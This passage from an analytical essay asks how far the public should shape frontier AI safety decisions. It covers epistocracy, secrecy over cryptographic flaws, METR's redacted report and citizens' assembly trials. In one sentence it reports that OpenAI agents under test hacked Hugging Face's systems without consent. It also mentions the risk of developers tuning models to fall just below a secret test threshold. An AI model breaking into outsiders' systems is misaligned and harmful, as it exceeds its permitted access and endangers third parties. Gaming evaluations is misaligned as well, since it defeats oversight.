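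Some people who want strict rules prefer to work quietly with officials. Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2024 that radical public demands can make a cause and its allies look unreasonable to busy policymakers, who rely on signs of credibility and consensus. He thought the more effective people in Washington look for small wins that make the next step easier, though he said he knew of little systematic evidence either way. In 2023, Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, had argued instead that people worried about AI had neglected the public and should ask openly for a pause.

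Working on AI safety policy out of public view has a plausible advantage if public campaigns would make safety a partisan issue. There are signs of that in the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll, and in the importance Trump's voters place on beating China. But neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

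Levin's approach also resembles that of the English guardians. Even a very good rule that officials agree on in private will have few defenders if a new administration wants to drop it, as Trump did with Biden's testing requirement, because most people will never have heard of it.

### Four routes from opinion to decision

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

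These conditions divide the decision rather well. Scientists would judge whether superintelligence was safe and controllable, and the public would judge whether it wanted it, so neither could approve it alone. But the statement is not binding, and it does not specify who would measure public buy-in or whose public counts. A poll would measure this poorly because the answers depend so much on the question, and a referendum in one country would leave out most of the people at risk.

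Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to turn similar demands into law in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use, which is the kind of bad rule that critics of policy driven by public alarm expect. But Congress can still narrow the bill, and Casar himself spoke that month of prioritising a smaller ban, on AI that builds better AI.

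On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. The suit cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported. A lawsuit forces a powerful company to answer regardless of its lobbying, but a judge would then decide a question of national policy under a law that Californian legislators wrote for other purposes. Critics who object to giving an expert commission that power have much the same reason to object to giving it to a court.

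Campaigners also influence what politicians hear about public opinion. In an April memo, Public Citizen (2026) told lawmakers that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The polls support the memo's claim about regulation but not this one. Almost half of respondents in the Wisconsin survey disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

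Companies and investors have more money to spend on influencing AI policy than campaigners do. Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen's firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million for the 2026 elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. When Bores, who had sponsored a safety law, ran for Congress, the industry made him one of its main targets, and he lost. His defeat does not prove that the money worked, but other legislators can see it and may decide that an issue ranked thirteenth out of thirteen is not worth the trouble.

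Public opinion has had more effect on data centres. Quinnipiac found that 72 per cent of people would oppose one in their community, up from 65 per cent in March, and Claims Journal reported before the midterms that many candidates in both parties were running against AI expansion. Unlike a new model, a data centre usually needs permission from local officials, who are elected by the people who live near it and see its effect on their electricity bills.

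## Do catastrophic stakes, speed or dangerous information justify keeping the public out?

Some people who would let voters decide about sentencing or data centres make an exception for the most dangerous AI models. They argue that a mistake could kill millions, that models improve faster than any legislature can act, or that an open debate would give criminals dangerous knowledge. Each argument may justify one way of keeping the public out but not another. A developer can withhold a method (such as a way to break a cipher), make a single decision without asking anyone, or write the rule for all such decisions in private.

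### Knowing better and having the right to decide

The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best-known recent case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he asks us to imagine jurors who convict a defendant without considering the evidence, or because someone bribed them. The defendant surely has a right not to be punished on such a jury's verdict. Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to have incompetent political decisions put their lives and liberty at serious risk. He also thinks most voters are incompetent, because one vote so rarely changes a result that they have little reason to study the issues.

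Catastrophic stakes strengthen this argument, since democracies rely heavily on correcting their mistakes. California's voters refused to soften the three-strikes law in 2004, but in 2012 they passed a fairly similar measure, Proposition 36. The law improved, but too late for prisoners who had already served the extra years. After an engineered pandemic, there might be no second vote to correct the mistake.

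The philosopher David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference from expert to boss a fallacy because he thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Raz, by contrast, thinks better results can be enough to make an authority legitimate. Estlund adds that any group chosen for its education may share biases that do more harm than its knowledge does good. The Pew survey found that AI experts expect far more benefit from AI than the public does, which could reflect either their knowledge or such a bias.

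Brennan can accept most of this. He claims that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others, which doesn't require him to claim that competent people have a right to rule. But his argument then gives an AI company little support, because showing that the public is unfit to decide does not show that the company is entitled to. The company's stake in the decision also counts against it, just as a court would dismiss even an able juror who stood to gain from the verdict.

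Brennan considers an arrangement in which elected bodies make laws and a council of knowledgeable people can veto them. A similar arrangement for AI would let experts block a release but not approve one alone, which a company's own experts can now do in the United States.

A second body can make releases safer even if it knows less than the first. Suppose a developer's experts would wrongly approve one dangerous model in ten, and a less expert public body would wrongly approve one in five. If their mistakes are independent and both must agree, only one dangerous model in fifty gets through. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both would rely on many of the same tests and so make some of the same mistakes. Requiring both to agree also blocks more safe models. If each body wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, again independently, together they reject 19 per cent. Someone who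 thinks that delay leads to many deaths could reasonably object to that, but they would be objecting to caution, whereas the argument from stakes was supposed to be about avoiding disaster.

Estlund thinks a democratic procedure has authority only if it does better than chance, especially at avoiding disasters such as war, famine and epidemic. So even he would have a reason to limit public involvement if it made an AI catastrophe more likely. The 2026 polls do not suggest that it would, since most Americans wanted more caution than they were getting. But a public that feared losing to China might push for less caution.

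### Who bears the danger

The usual reason for insulating decisions about punishment from public opinion is to protect a minority from the voters. That reason is much weaker for catastrophic risks from AI, at least among people who can vote, because a majority that accepts too high a risk of an engineered pandemic can catch the disease itself.

Most of the people at risk can't vote on the matter, though. About 96 per cent of the world's population lives outside the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. In 2026, models under test also entered outsiders' systems without their consent, including those of Hugging Face, an AI model platform that OpenAI agents hacked in July, according to a House of Commons committee chair's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

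Foreign politicians can do little about these decisions except ask questions. After Anthropic postponed work on its next model in November, the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether the British government had discussed with Washington the postponement and proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. The minister, Chris Elmore, replied in *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026) that Britain engages regularly with the United States and tests the most capable models before their release. He did not say whether they had discussed either subject. British voters can hold Elmore responsible for that answer, but they have no power over the people who make the decisions.

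The all-affected principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed a version of it in 1970, and the principle seems to fit frontier AI safety decisions well. It would give a say to Hugging Face's users and to people in countries without an AI industry, whether or not they buy a chatbot.

The principle needs limits. Robert Nozick pointed out that if four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. She has the right to decide, even if her decision makes someone else miserable. A company can make a similar argument about its own software, but the comparison fails once the software puts strangers in physical danger. The suitors have no right to marry her, whereas strangers do have a right not to be killed.

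Robert Goodin pointed out that we often cannot tell whom a decision will affect until someone has made it, and the result depends partly on who takes part. If we include everyone it might affect, almost everyone gets a vote on almost everything. That is less absurd for catastrophic AI risk, which does threaten almost everyone, but no institution exists in which eight billion people could vote. A stricter principle that counted only people whom a decision binds or coerces would be easier to apply, but it would leave out a foreigner who dies in a resulting pandemic.

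People can also have a say without having a vote. Children and hospital patients rely on others to speak for them, and future people can be represented only this way. In Wales, a 2015 Act lets the Future Generations Commissioner make recommendations to public bodies, which must publish a response but may refuse to follow them. A similar officer could make a developer or regulator respond to concerns raised on behalf of people not yet born. The officer would have to guess what those people would want, which may include the cures AI could bring as well as protection from its dangers.

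The strongest version of the old argument for insulation still applies to people abroad and in the future, whom American voters might treat much as voters elsewhere treat prisoners. The remedy would be a body with a duty to protect those people. A company has no such duty, except for the loose one in Anthropic's charter, which the people it is meant to protect could not enforce.

### No time to ask

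If every release had to wait for a law or a citizens' assembly, the debate would always be about an old model. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos about two months after that. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for a kind of system that the original proposal had hardly considered. A citizens' assembly is quicker, but it still usually takes months.

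Punishment policy has no real equivalent to an urgent AI safety decision. Penalties don't need to be revised within days, and the Sentencing Commission can work on a yearly timetable. When politicians do rush, they are usually responding to a notorious crime, and defenders of insulation want to slow them down.

The argument from speed is strongest in an emergency. Suppose a developer's staff learn that users have found a way to make a released model design a pathogen. The staff should block that use at once, without holding a consultation first. Even Estlund's theory allows for this. He describes a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells an uninjured passenger to help her with the wounded. It would be wrong for the passenger to refuse, so Estlund thinks she has authority over him whether he agrees or not. But her authority lasts only for the emergency, and it does not entitle her to rewrite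 the airline's safety rules afterwards.

Emergency powers are also easy to abuse. In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within a week of Fable 5's release. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), a scathing blog post, attributes this to a six-year-old grudge. Whether or not that is right, a published test for such orders and a duty to give reasons within a few days would help outsiders judge whether an order was motivated by safety or by a grudge.

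Legislatures can write such tests in advance and can move fast when they have to. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. Parliament had little time to examine it, and public debate came late. But most of the Act's temporary powers would expire after two years, and the Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep them.

Much of a safety threshold also goes out of date more slowly than the models do. A test of whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work may be useless within a year, but the highest chance of a thousand deaths that people will accept in return for AI's benefits does not change with every new model. The speed of AI development is therefore a fair reason to let specialists revise capability thresholds quickly, but a poor reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

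*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) proposes that Congress write specific duties into law, with firm deadlines and default rules that take effect if an agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. If the Environmental Protection Agency did not set treatment standards for certain wastes by a fixed date, companies could no longer bury them. Delay normally suits companies that dislike regulation, but here it would have cost them money. An AI law could forbid the release of models above some level of capability until a regulator had set a limit. Such a default would be crude and might hold up harmless models.

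Some of the proposals Kornbluh lists would give experts decisions that are not purely technical. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. Choosing safeguards also means deciding how much danger should remain, and unless Congress decided that itself, the experts would do so as they chose the safeguards.

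The pace of AI is also partly a choice. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay and wants the federal government to be able to pause training. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Six weeks is too short to pass a law, and almost no public process could be completed in 14 days. Still, a company that can pause training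 to improve its security could also pause while a legislature debates, if its competitors did the same.

### The argument from rivalry

If some developers or countries slow down for public debate, their competitors may not. That is why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it is the reason Trump gives for opposing a slowdown. This is the most serious form of the argument from speed, because people who take time to debate may end up living with models that others chose to build.

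The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think this problem is real but easier to solve than people suppose. In Landemore (2026), *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, they compare it to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who stay together can catch a stag, but each may leave to catch a hare if he doubts that the others will stay. They reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

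Invented numbers show the difference. The table gives the value to one company of each outcome.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. The company therefore needs good evidence that its rival will slow down, which inspections could supply, but it doesn't need to be forced. Suppose instead that racing ahead alone is worth 5 rather than 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*, so the company does better by racing however much it trusts its rival.

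Which game the companies and countries are playing depends on how dangerous they think AI is. A government that fears a disaster will value a shared slowdown more than a lead, but one that thinks the danger is exaggerated may prefer the lead, and Landemore and Tang's solution will not persuade it. Landemore and Tang do have some evidence on their side. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman publicly agreed within hours, although he didn't have to give anything up to say so.

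If Landemore and Tang are right, rivalry is a reason for more openness. They argue that a rival government would need evidence from a source it trusts, so it cannot be reassured by evaluators whom the companies engage and who judge against the companies' own thresholds. They want a global citizens' assembly to act as a credible witness.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject the premise of an AI arms race as unsubstantiated, and add that even during the Cold War, the United States set safety limits for nuclear systems through elected representatives and regulators. The precedent is useful, but they make the history sound more democratic than it was. Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it kept a good deal secret. The precedent still shows that a country can have public safety limits during an arms race, though it may have to struggle to get them.

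Urgency can even be a reason to tell people more. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They made the warning public because hospitals and waterworks can't prepare for a danger they don't know about.

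### A secret about cryptography

Some facts are dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest US standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

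The case for withholding the methods is very strong. A software company can often repair a flaw in days, but these weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own until the first half of 2027. An attacker who learned the method would have months to use it, and the public would gain nothing from debating it. There is also an argument for not naming the affected algorithms, because a capable rival who knows that an attack exists knows where to look.

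Secrecy still had a drawback, because it left people to guess how serious the discovery was. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government explained whether the discovery only weakened some standards or broke them completely. People online speculated, among other things, that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The joint statement came after a week of this speculation.

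In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published detailed accounts of an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The two cases suggest publishing a result unless someone could use it against a working system, a sensible rule that anyone can debate without knowing how to break a cipher.

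People can also debate whether companies should look for such weaknesses at all. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that early discovery gives defenders time and that stopping American research would not stop research elsewhere. They may well be right, but most people first heard about the research after the companies had already done it.

### A secret about the speed of research

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Plausible values ranged widely, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

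Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table describing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

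This secret is harder to defend than the one about cryptography. Some of the evidence may show others how to speed up research, and someone who wants AI to slow down has a good reason not to spread it. But the same evidence is worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company withheld it for safety or for profit.

The secret also concerned Anthropic's own safety rule, which applies extra requirements when AI enables about two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. That number is very useful to a reader who wants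 to know whether Anthropic has reached its threshold, and it reveals almost nothing to a rival about how to speed up research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. We do not know whether METR's work influenced that decision.

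A House of Commons committee asked for the full report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that a good reason not to publish something may not be a good reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

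That seems right, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Parliaments already handle more sensitive material. Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee read secret documents about the spy agencies, and their published reports show where text is missing. Anthropic could fairly say that it gave METR access voluntarily, and that companies will be less willing to do this if they expect every document to reach a legislature. But this is a reason for the law to require access, so that the most open company is not at a disadvantage.

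### Debating what to keep secret

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) writes that a democracy needs some policies that would fail if everyone knew the details, but that citizens can't hold anyone responsible for what they don't know about. He argues that a secret can still be legitimate if the decision to keep it is open to public debate. For instance, drivers can argue about whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are.

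Officials tend to answer that secrecy is necessary. Leiden University's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) describes how the British government refused to release Cabinet minutes about the invasion of Iraq, arguing that effective Cabinet government depended on confidentiality. The people who judged the secrecy necessary were members of the government whose decision was in question. Thompson's condition addresses this problem by letting other people challenge the judgement.

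The cryptography announcement satisfies much of his condition. The companies admitted that they had a secret, described it roughly, explained why they were keeping it and named whom they had told. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But the companies did not say when they would release the methods or who would decide. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Replacing cryptography takes so long that a fixed release date could be reckless here, but the companies could safely have set a date for reviewing the secret.

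METR's right to reveal that there were redactions also fits Thompson's idea. Without it, readers might have thought they were seeing all the important evidence. However, the public can only complain about Anthropic's redactions, and no elected body has overruled one. Thompson was writing about governments, which eventually have to answer questions about their secrets from legislators and voters. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* connects secrecy to the idea that a legitimate state's decisions bind people because of who made them, whatever their content. A private company has no such authority, so it cannot defend its secrets on that basis.

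The classified threshold for American government testing is the hardest to justify, because the rule itself is secret. A developer that knew the exact figure might train its model to score just below it. A government could keep the details of its tests secret for that reason and still publish the level of risk it is trying to prevent. Tax authorities similarly hide how they choose whom to audit, since taxpayers who knew might cheat more cleverly, but tax rates are public and people vote for politicians who promise to change them.

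Dangerous information has hardly any equivalent in punishment policy. Courts sometimes protect a witness's name or a police method, but nobody can use a sentencing table as a weapon. A secret table would also be unjust, since people should be able to find out the punishment for an act before they commit it. AI developers therefore have a reason for secrecy that a sentencing commission lacks, and it can justify withholding a method while it is dangerous. It can sometimes justify hiding a single decision for a while, for example if announcing that a company has held back a model would alert attackers to a flaw. But it's hard to see how knowing that the risk limit was 1 in 10,000 would let anyone carry out an attack.

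## Which forms of public involvement have been tried, and did they change anything?

If a limit on risk can safely be public, the public could help set it. Polls are poorly suited to this because they give only "broad indicators" of how people would judge a proposal, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Election campaigns have the faults that defenders of insulation complain about. Many reformers therefore favour a deliberative mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and give a judgement. The 1994 deliberative poll on crime in Manchester was one, and the juries that Dzur admires work in a similar way.

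### How a mini-public works

Organisers of citizens' assemblies begin with a lottery. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, according to the EPFL AI Center, a university institute in Lausanne. Most people decline the invitation, so organisers usually draw again from those who accept, to make the final group resemble the population.

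The members then receive a briefing. Ideally, people on different sides of the question have checked it for balance. The members question experts, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and record a judgement. In a citizens' assembly they write recommendations and vote on them. A deliberative poll, like the one in Manchester, ends with a questionnaire instead.

The Swiss assembly had 40 members, which is few. Suppose exactly half the population would favour a strict limit on risk after going through the same process. In a random group of 40, the share in favour would usually fall anywhere between 35 and 65 per cent, so a narrow majority tells us little. This is one reason to look for agreement well beyond a bare majority, as DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends. If a limit needed 30 votes out of 40, an evenly divided public would produce a group that adopted it only about once in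 900 draws. (The calculation treats the votes as independent, which they are not once people have spent several weekends persuading one another.)

Mini-publics have changed national policy, most clearly when politicians had a definite next step ready. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendation, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, cites both countries as evidence that the machinery for involving citizens exists, but says it lacks a mandate for AI.

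### The trials on AI

Companies have run or supported most of the trials on AI. In 2023 Anthropic worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, on Collective Constitutional AI. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and voted on principles for a "constitution", the list of principles that the company uses in training a model. Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly reworded the rest and trained a research model on the result. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own list. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to help train a model it released.

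A small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model itself and a handful of outside experts. The difficulty of reaching people can't explain why so few were consulted. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries, in a single week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

OpenAI's first effort, also in 2023, was a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. It paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of asking the public how AI should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

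The company ran its own trial two years later. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some changes as a result, postponed others and rejected the rest.

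This is the clearest case of public input changing a company's rules, but the participants did not deliberate. They judged each answer alone, did not review the Model Spec, and never saw the final proposals to check that OpenAI had understood them. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

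Meta's Community Forums were closer to a true mini-public. The first one with Stanford University, in 2022, brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two more followed on generative AI, covering questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* reports that people in this kind of forum accepted many uses of chatbots provided that users were properly informed. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the commitment was "very real" but that the company would have to "figure out" how best to use such input, so Meta had apparently not decided this before asking the public.

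In November 2025 Stanford held an industry-wide forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act for a user. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profits vetted the briefing, and that the participants came from the United States and India. The participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but less so if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. The article quotes executives who praise the forum, but it reports no product decision that the forum changed.

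Two trials in 2025 looked more like ordinary politics. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people but does not cover generative AI. The poll had control groups, which the Manchester poll lacked, so its results are better evidence of how deliberation affects opinion. The other trial, a Swiss assembly, made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The center offers the proposals to policymakers as a non-binding "compass".

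None of these trials was used to set a safety threshold or to decide whether a company should release a model. Most were about how an AI product should behave once people were using it.

### How much power changed hands?

Ovadya and colleagues provide a way to grade such exercises, called the Democracy Levels, based partly on the scale for self-driving cars, on which control passes from the driver to the machine in steps.

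At level 0, a company or regulator decides alone. At level 1, it asks the public for advice and interprets the answer as it likes. At level 2, the public process produces a complete rule, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a method fixed beforehand. At level 3, the result is binding. At level 4, the authority has also promised to start a binding process whenever a certain condition is met. At level 5, the public system itself decides when and how to hold such processes.

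Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's trial and Meta's forums at level 1. The other grades in the table apply their definitions.

| Trial | Participants | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | 1 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | Ten research teams | None, since they tested methods |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each, by Landemore's count | 1 |
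| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | 1 |
| Stanford's poll on Colorado's act, 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 from Colorado | 1 at most |
| Stanford's industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 | 1 |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 | 1 at most |

Before the trial began, Anthropic could have published its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles. This would not have been technically hard, and it would have raised the trial to level 2. A company can also choose to bind itself to outside decisions, as Meta does by letting its Oversight Board make binding decisions about individual posts on its social networks. Ovadya and colleagues place this arrangement at level 4, although they note that the board was never meant to represent the public.

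The scale measures how much power an authority gives away, regardless of the decision's importance, so a binding vote on a chatbot's tone would rank above advice on whether to release a dangerous model. Ovadya and colleagues deal with this by grading each kind of decision separately. They think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision harms or benefits third parties, those people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Their examples include setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. By these criteria, the trials have consulted people about the wrong decisions.

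### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed something much more ambitious, a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. They describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The companies' main argument against binding rules is that China would win, so ending the race between the two countries would remove the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

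They treat both races as stag hunts, so they think each side mainly needs to trust the other. That trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe, which would be the assembly. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which would help with verification.

A witness's usefulness also depends on how often it is fooled, as well as on its independence. Suppose a company will slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival is slowing down too, and it starts out 50 per cent sure. A witness then reports that the rival has slowed. If the witness would report this 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 30 per cent of the time when it was false, the company should now be 75 per cent sure, and it slows down. If the witness would instead make a false report 60 per cent of the time when the rival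 had not slowed, the company should be only 60 per cent sure, and it keeps racing.

Ordinary citizens cannot detect a secret training run, so that error rate depends almost entirely on the inspectors. Citizens could add a reason to believe that nobody had doctored the inspectors' findings, but even this would be hard to achieve between rivals. American officials might doubt that the Chinese members felt free to speak, and Chinese officials might distrust an assembly that had learned about AI mainly from American experts.

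In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for choosing citizens by lot to govern AI. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants assemblies chosen this way to be central to international AI governance. In August 2026 Landemore proposed a quick way to start, in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then debate the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would lead up to a global assembly that could ratify or replace the earlier texts. She thinks the United Nations would be the natural convener.

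Landemore acknowledges the first stage's defects. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and she cites an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. The first stage also relies on the companies from which she and Tang want the assembly to be independent.

The final text would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring. That might be enough for governments that already want a shared slowdown, but not for one that would rather win the AI race.

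### Advice that nobody has to take

In 1969 the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein warned that powerful people can use public participation to claim they have considered every side while keeping things as they are. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies her warning to AI companies, which decide when to consult, what to ask and whether the advice is feasible. A company can therefore avoid unwelcome advice by asking only harmless questions, without rigging the answers.

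The trials fit this description fairly well. OpenAI chose its prompts in advance. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the forum on agents would gather feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering". Vetting the briefing protected participants from slanted evidence, but it could not add questions the companies preferred to avoid, such as whether they should build more capable agents at all.

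Ovadya and colleagues reply that organisations need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. A binding process with badly informed members could lock in a bad decision. That was a good reason to begin with advisory processes in 2023, but Anthropic's return to an internal team in 2026 suggests that practice alone does not lead to more power. Ovadya and colleagues also argue that companies should not leave everything to government, because companies understand their systems better and can act faster. That is a reason for companies to consult people now, but not for letting companies keep the veto.

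Giving participants control over the agenda is easier than giving them power over decisions. Since 2019 the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of citizens, chosen by lot, that picks the subjects for citizens' assemblies. The regional parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a standing assembly on AI and society in Britain. If that assembly could choose its own subjects, it could ask about release decisions even if the companies didn't want to discuss them.

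### Lafont's objection

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving even well-run mini-publics the power to decide, because deliberation changes people's minds. The members of an assembly may begin as a fair sample of the public, but by the end they hold views the public does not share. If their decision is binding, everyone else must obey people they did not choose and cannot remove, for reasons they have not had a chance to consider, which Lafont calls blind deference.

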